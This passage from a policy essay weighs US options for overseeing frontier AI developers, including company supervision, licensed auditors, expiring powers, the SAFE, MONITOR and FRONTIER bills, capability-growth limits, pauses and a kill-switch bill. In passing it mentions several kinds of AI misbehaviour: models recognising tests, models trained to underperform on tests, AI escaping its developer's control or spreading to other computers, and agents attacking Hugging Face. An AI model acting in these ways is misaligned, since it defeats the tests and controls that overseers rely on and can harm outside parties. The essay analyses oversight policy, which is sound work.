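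A test of an AI model could lag in the same way, especially since models are getting better at recognising tests. Someone other than the developer also has to decide when a model has crossed the threshold, whereas Anthropic currently makes that decision itself for its thresholds.

### Supervising companies instead of products

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, thinks AI oversight should look more like bank supervision than drug approval. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said governments should choose which companies to supervise based on how much each spends on research and development, because thresholds for training compute will become outdated. This spending is tax-deductible, so companies track it carefully and would rather overstate it than hide it. Supervisors would look at how the whole company manages risk and send it written notices,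 called "matters requiring attention", when they found a problem.

An approval process as slow as the FDA's would take longer than many AI models stay current. Supervisors already inside a company would not have to wait for an application and could examine models the company never intended to sell. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, also wants independent monitors inside every leading developer. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argues that only a law can make all of these developers accept monitors.

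Supervision fails when nobody enforces the warnings. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The supervisors had found many of the right problems but had not made the bank fix them. A supervisor of AI companies would need to set deadlines and have the power to stop a training run when a company missed one. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that modified a powerful model someone else had published.

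### Private auditors with a government licence

A government that can't hire enough experts can license private ones. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, relied on "independent verification organisations". According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball works, one of these would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk. A separate auditor would check that the company followed the framework.

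Private auditors can pay much higher salaries than the civil service, which might shorten hiring by up to a year. Fathom, which promotes private auditing, argues that competing auditors could also keep improving their methods without waiting for a new law. But the government would have to write licensing rules first, and most of the auditors don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. That is probably right if Congress pays for the testers, but doubtful on the federal testing centre's current budget.

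How auditors are chosen and paid can strongly affect how honestly they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. The White House has asked AI companies to hire their own auditors by December 31, which is closer to Gujarat's original system than to the one tested in the experiment.

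### Powers that expire

Legislators are more willing to grant a strong power if it ends on a fixed date. One reason Congress passed the Patriot Act so quickly was that several of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. An expiry date could plausibly save months of argument over an AI law, though nobody can measure this well. It protects less against abuse than it seems to, because legislators can later remove it, as Congress did in 2006 when it made most of those surveillance powers permanent.

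Expiry can also destroy a useful check. From 2007, the Department of Homeland Security inspected security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but the programme lapsed after one senator objected to a quick vote. Opponents of an AI regulator would likewise need to block only one renewal. Congress could reduce the danger by voting a year early and letting existing safety orders stay in force if it missed the deadline.

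### AI tools for regulators

Regulators could use AI to search company records, compare safety reports and draft rules. While working on the White House plan, Ball asked AI models to list every legal power the government had on a given subject, and found them very good at this. He was less impressed by their attempts to write a whole statute. A major American rule takes two and a half years. If analysis and drafting take up half of that time, and AI doubles their speed, the rule arrives about seven months sooner. AI can't shorten a public comment period or make a judge hear a case earlier.

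The obstacles are often mundane. Ball described agencies that had money left over from unfilled jobs but couldn't spend it on AI, because AI came out of the computing budget. Some young officials use their personal accounts instead, partly to keep their questions out of public records, but this would not be a safe way to handle a developer's secrets. Companies have the same tools and could use them to flood an agency with long comments that it has to answer. Relying on a developer's own model to inspect that developer would also compromise a regulator's independence.

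### Three bills in Congress

Three federal bills now combine several of these ideas. According to Targeted News Service, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

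| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | A Democrat | A Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
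| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by refusing approval | The government |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

MONITOR would control releases most strictly, but SAFE would catch more, because its evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. SAFE would make developers liable when their models did something unintended that harmed outsiders, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that the bill has civil penalties and is "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

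That last point is a large change from the draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought the June draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing because it overrode state laws. In September, Carson's group ARI and more than a dozen other organisations told Senate leaders that they would accept nothing less than binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and the survival of state laws (ARI, 2026). SAFE comes closest to meeting those demands. But many Republicans wanted to override state laws in return for safety rules, and Obernolte has not put his name to the revised FRONTIER Act.

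SAFE is still a discussion draft, and bills already introduced, such as MONITOR, will expire when this Congress ends on January 3. The sponsors will need to introduce their bills in the new Congress. Democrats will control it, but a bill will still normally need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

### SAFE's limit on growth, and its delay

SAFE is the first of these bills to address the speed of AI progress directly. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre make each company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow. The centre could also limit what goes into developing a model, such as computing power, and require "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research.

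A growth limit might cap how much a company's AI could improve in a year on an agreed group of tests. A company that reached the limit would have to stop training or wait. AI ability has no natural unit, so the choice of tests would largely decide how strict the limit was. A company could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Computing power is easier to measure, but better methods have recently contributed more to progress. The centre would probably need to limit both test gains and computing power, and look closely at cases where the two didn't match.

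Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, which would be very fast, they wouldn't begin until December 2028. That could well be too late if the AI 2027 group is right. The delay may be reasonable, since hiring and rule-writing usually take one to two and a half years, and a rushed regulator might be unable to judge what it was regulating.

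Other bills would start sooner. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to write three sets of rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and fine companies at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes that bill but objects that it doesn't require disclosure before training or internal use. Agencies often miss deadlines, so the 90 days could easily become a year.

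The exception in SAFE is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders, which would begin almost immediately. For the first 18 months, though, the Secretary would have to learn about an emergency from the companies, whistleblowers or the news.

### Ways to slow development

A conditional pause begins when something alarming happens and ends when developers meet a stated condition. For example, after a serious escape by an AI model, developers might stop training larger models until outside testers confirmed that the cause had been fixed. Under a moratorium that lasts until someone decides to end it, the people who want to continue have to make the case for lifting it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad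 scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

Congress finds it hard to act, so it matters what happens to a pause if Congress doesn't vote. A pause that had to be renewed every six months would probably end by accident, while one that continued until Congress voted to end it might last long after the danger had passed. One proposal avoids both problems by pausing advanced development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. Companies would then have a strong reason to help the regulator open quickly, but anyone who wanted the pause to last would have a reason to obstruct it.

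A narrower option is to limit automated AI research, the part of development most likely to produce a sudden jump in capabilities. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). California has unusual leverage because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there. But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that federal preemption like that in the June draft could conflict with some of the proposals.

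Defining self-improvement will be difficult, because AI already helps with much of the work at these companies. A mandatory wait is easier to define. Suppose four generations of models separate today's AI from superintelligence, and each developer must wait 90 days before using a new model in its research. The waits would add up to about a year, compared with eight weeks under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

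Developers could also agree on a slowdown among themselves if the law let them. A bill from July would allow them to coordinate on delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk models, as long as they gave written notice first and had no purpose other than safety. The bill is modeled on a law that has let companies share information about cyberattacks for a decade (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). It would remove the antitrust problem that Amodei raised, but it wouldn't require developers to slow down.

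Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which is meant for emergencies, on July 23, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if it judged a system capable of catastrophic harm. The switch would work on a model running in its developer's data centres, but not on copies that someone had stolen or downloaded, or that had spread to other computers before anyone noticed. Throttling may be the more useful power, because officials will hesitate to switch off a system that hospitals and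 banks depend on.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection to a pause is that foreign rivals would catch up. If American developers are only months ahead, a two-year pause by America alone would probably end their lead. A pause of a few weeks would not, and developers could use it to secure their models against theft, which would protect the lead. A longer pause would need China's agreement, or at least good evidence that Chinese developers were slowing too.

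Another objection is that computing power would pile up during a pause. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and training methods become three times as efficient. After a two-year pause, developers could train a model with 36 times the effective computing power (4 × 9), and several years of progress might arrive in a few months. Regulators would have less chance to learn from the models in between. A limit on growth handles this better than a complete stop, because it can stay in place afterwards and make developers scale up gradually. Limiting new data centres would also help, but it would hurt many harmless uses of AI.

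Enforcement is easiest for large training runs, because they need data centres that are hard to hide. Research on better methods needs far less equipment, so a company could continue it quietly. Any serious limit on research would therefore depend on people inside the company reporting violations. America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects from large penalties, and an AI regulator could do the same. A more modest bill, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the federal testing centre track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. Without that information, no one could tell whether a limit on automated research was working.

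The most serious objection is that presidents could abuse this power. A president who can halt a model can threaten a company for political reasons, and the Commerce Secretary, who would hold the power under SAFE, works for the president. Ball also fears that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator and use it to protect jobs. But the White House already has an informal veto, with no published standard and no appeal. A law that defined the danger, gave the company a hearing within days and made each order expire would probably be safer than the informal veto, but only if the courts were willing to enforce it against the president.

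### What could work within two years?

Some proposals could be in operation by the end of 2027. Agencies can adopt AI tools and hire more testers without a new regulator, but they need Congress to fund this. The proposals to require a kill switch and to let companies coordinate are short and rely mostly on existing organisations. Emergency halting orders could also start in 2027 if Congress authorised them without waiting for the rest of SAFE. California's bills would normally take effect in January 2028 if the legislature and the new governor approved them next year.

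Basic supervision of companies could begin within two years, with a few dozen examiners and the tests that METR and the UK AI Security Institute already use. Simple trigger rules, such as a mandatory halt after an AI system escapes its developer's control, could also begin within two years, because an escape is easier to recognise than a level of ability. SAFE's main measures would probably take slightly more than two years to begin, even if the bill passed quickly.

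A system of licensed auditors would probably take two to four years to set up, because the government has to write the licensing rules and the auditors then have to hire people. Limits on the growth of capabilities could take longer, because they need tests that developers can't easily game. A national moratorium could start the day a president signed it, but it would be hard to sustain for long without a deal with China. A verified deal is likely to take three to five years.
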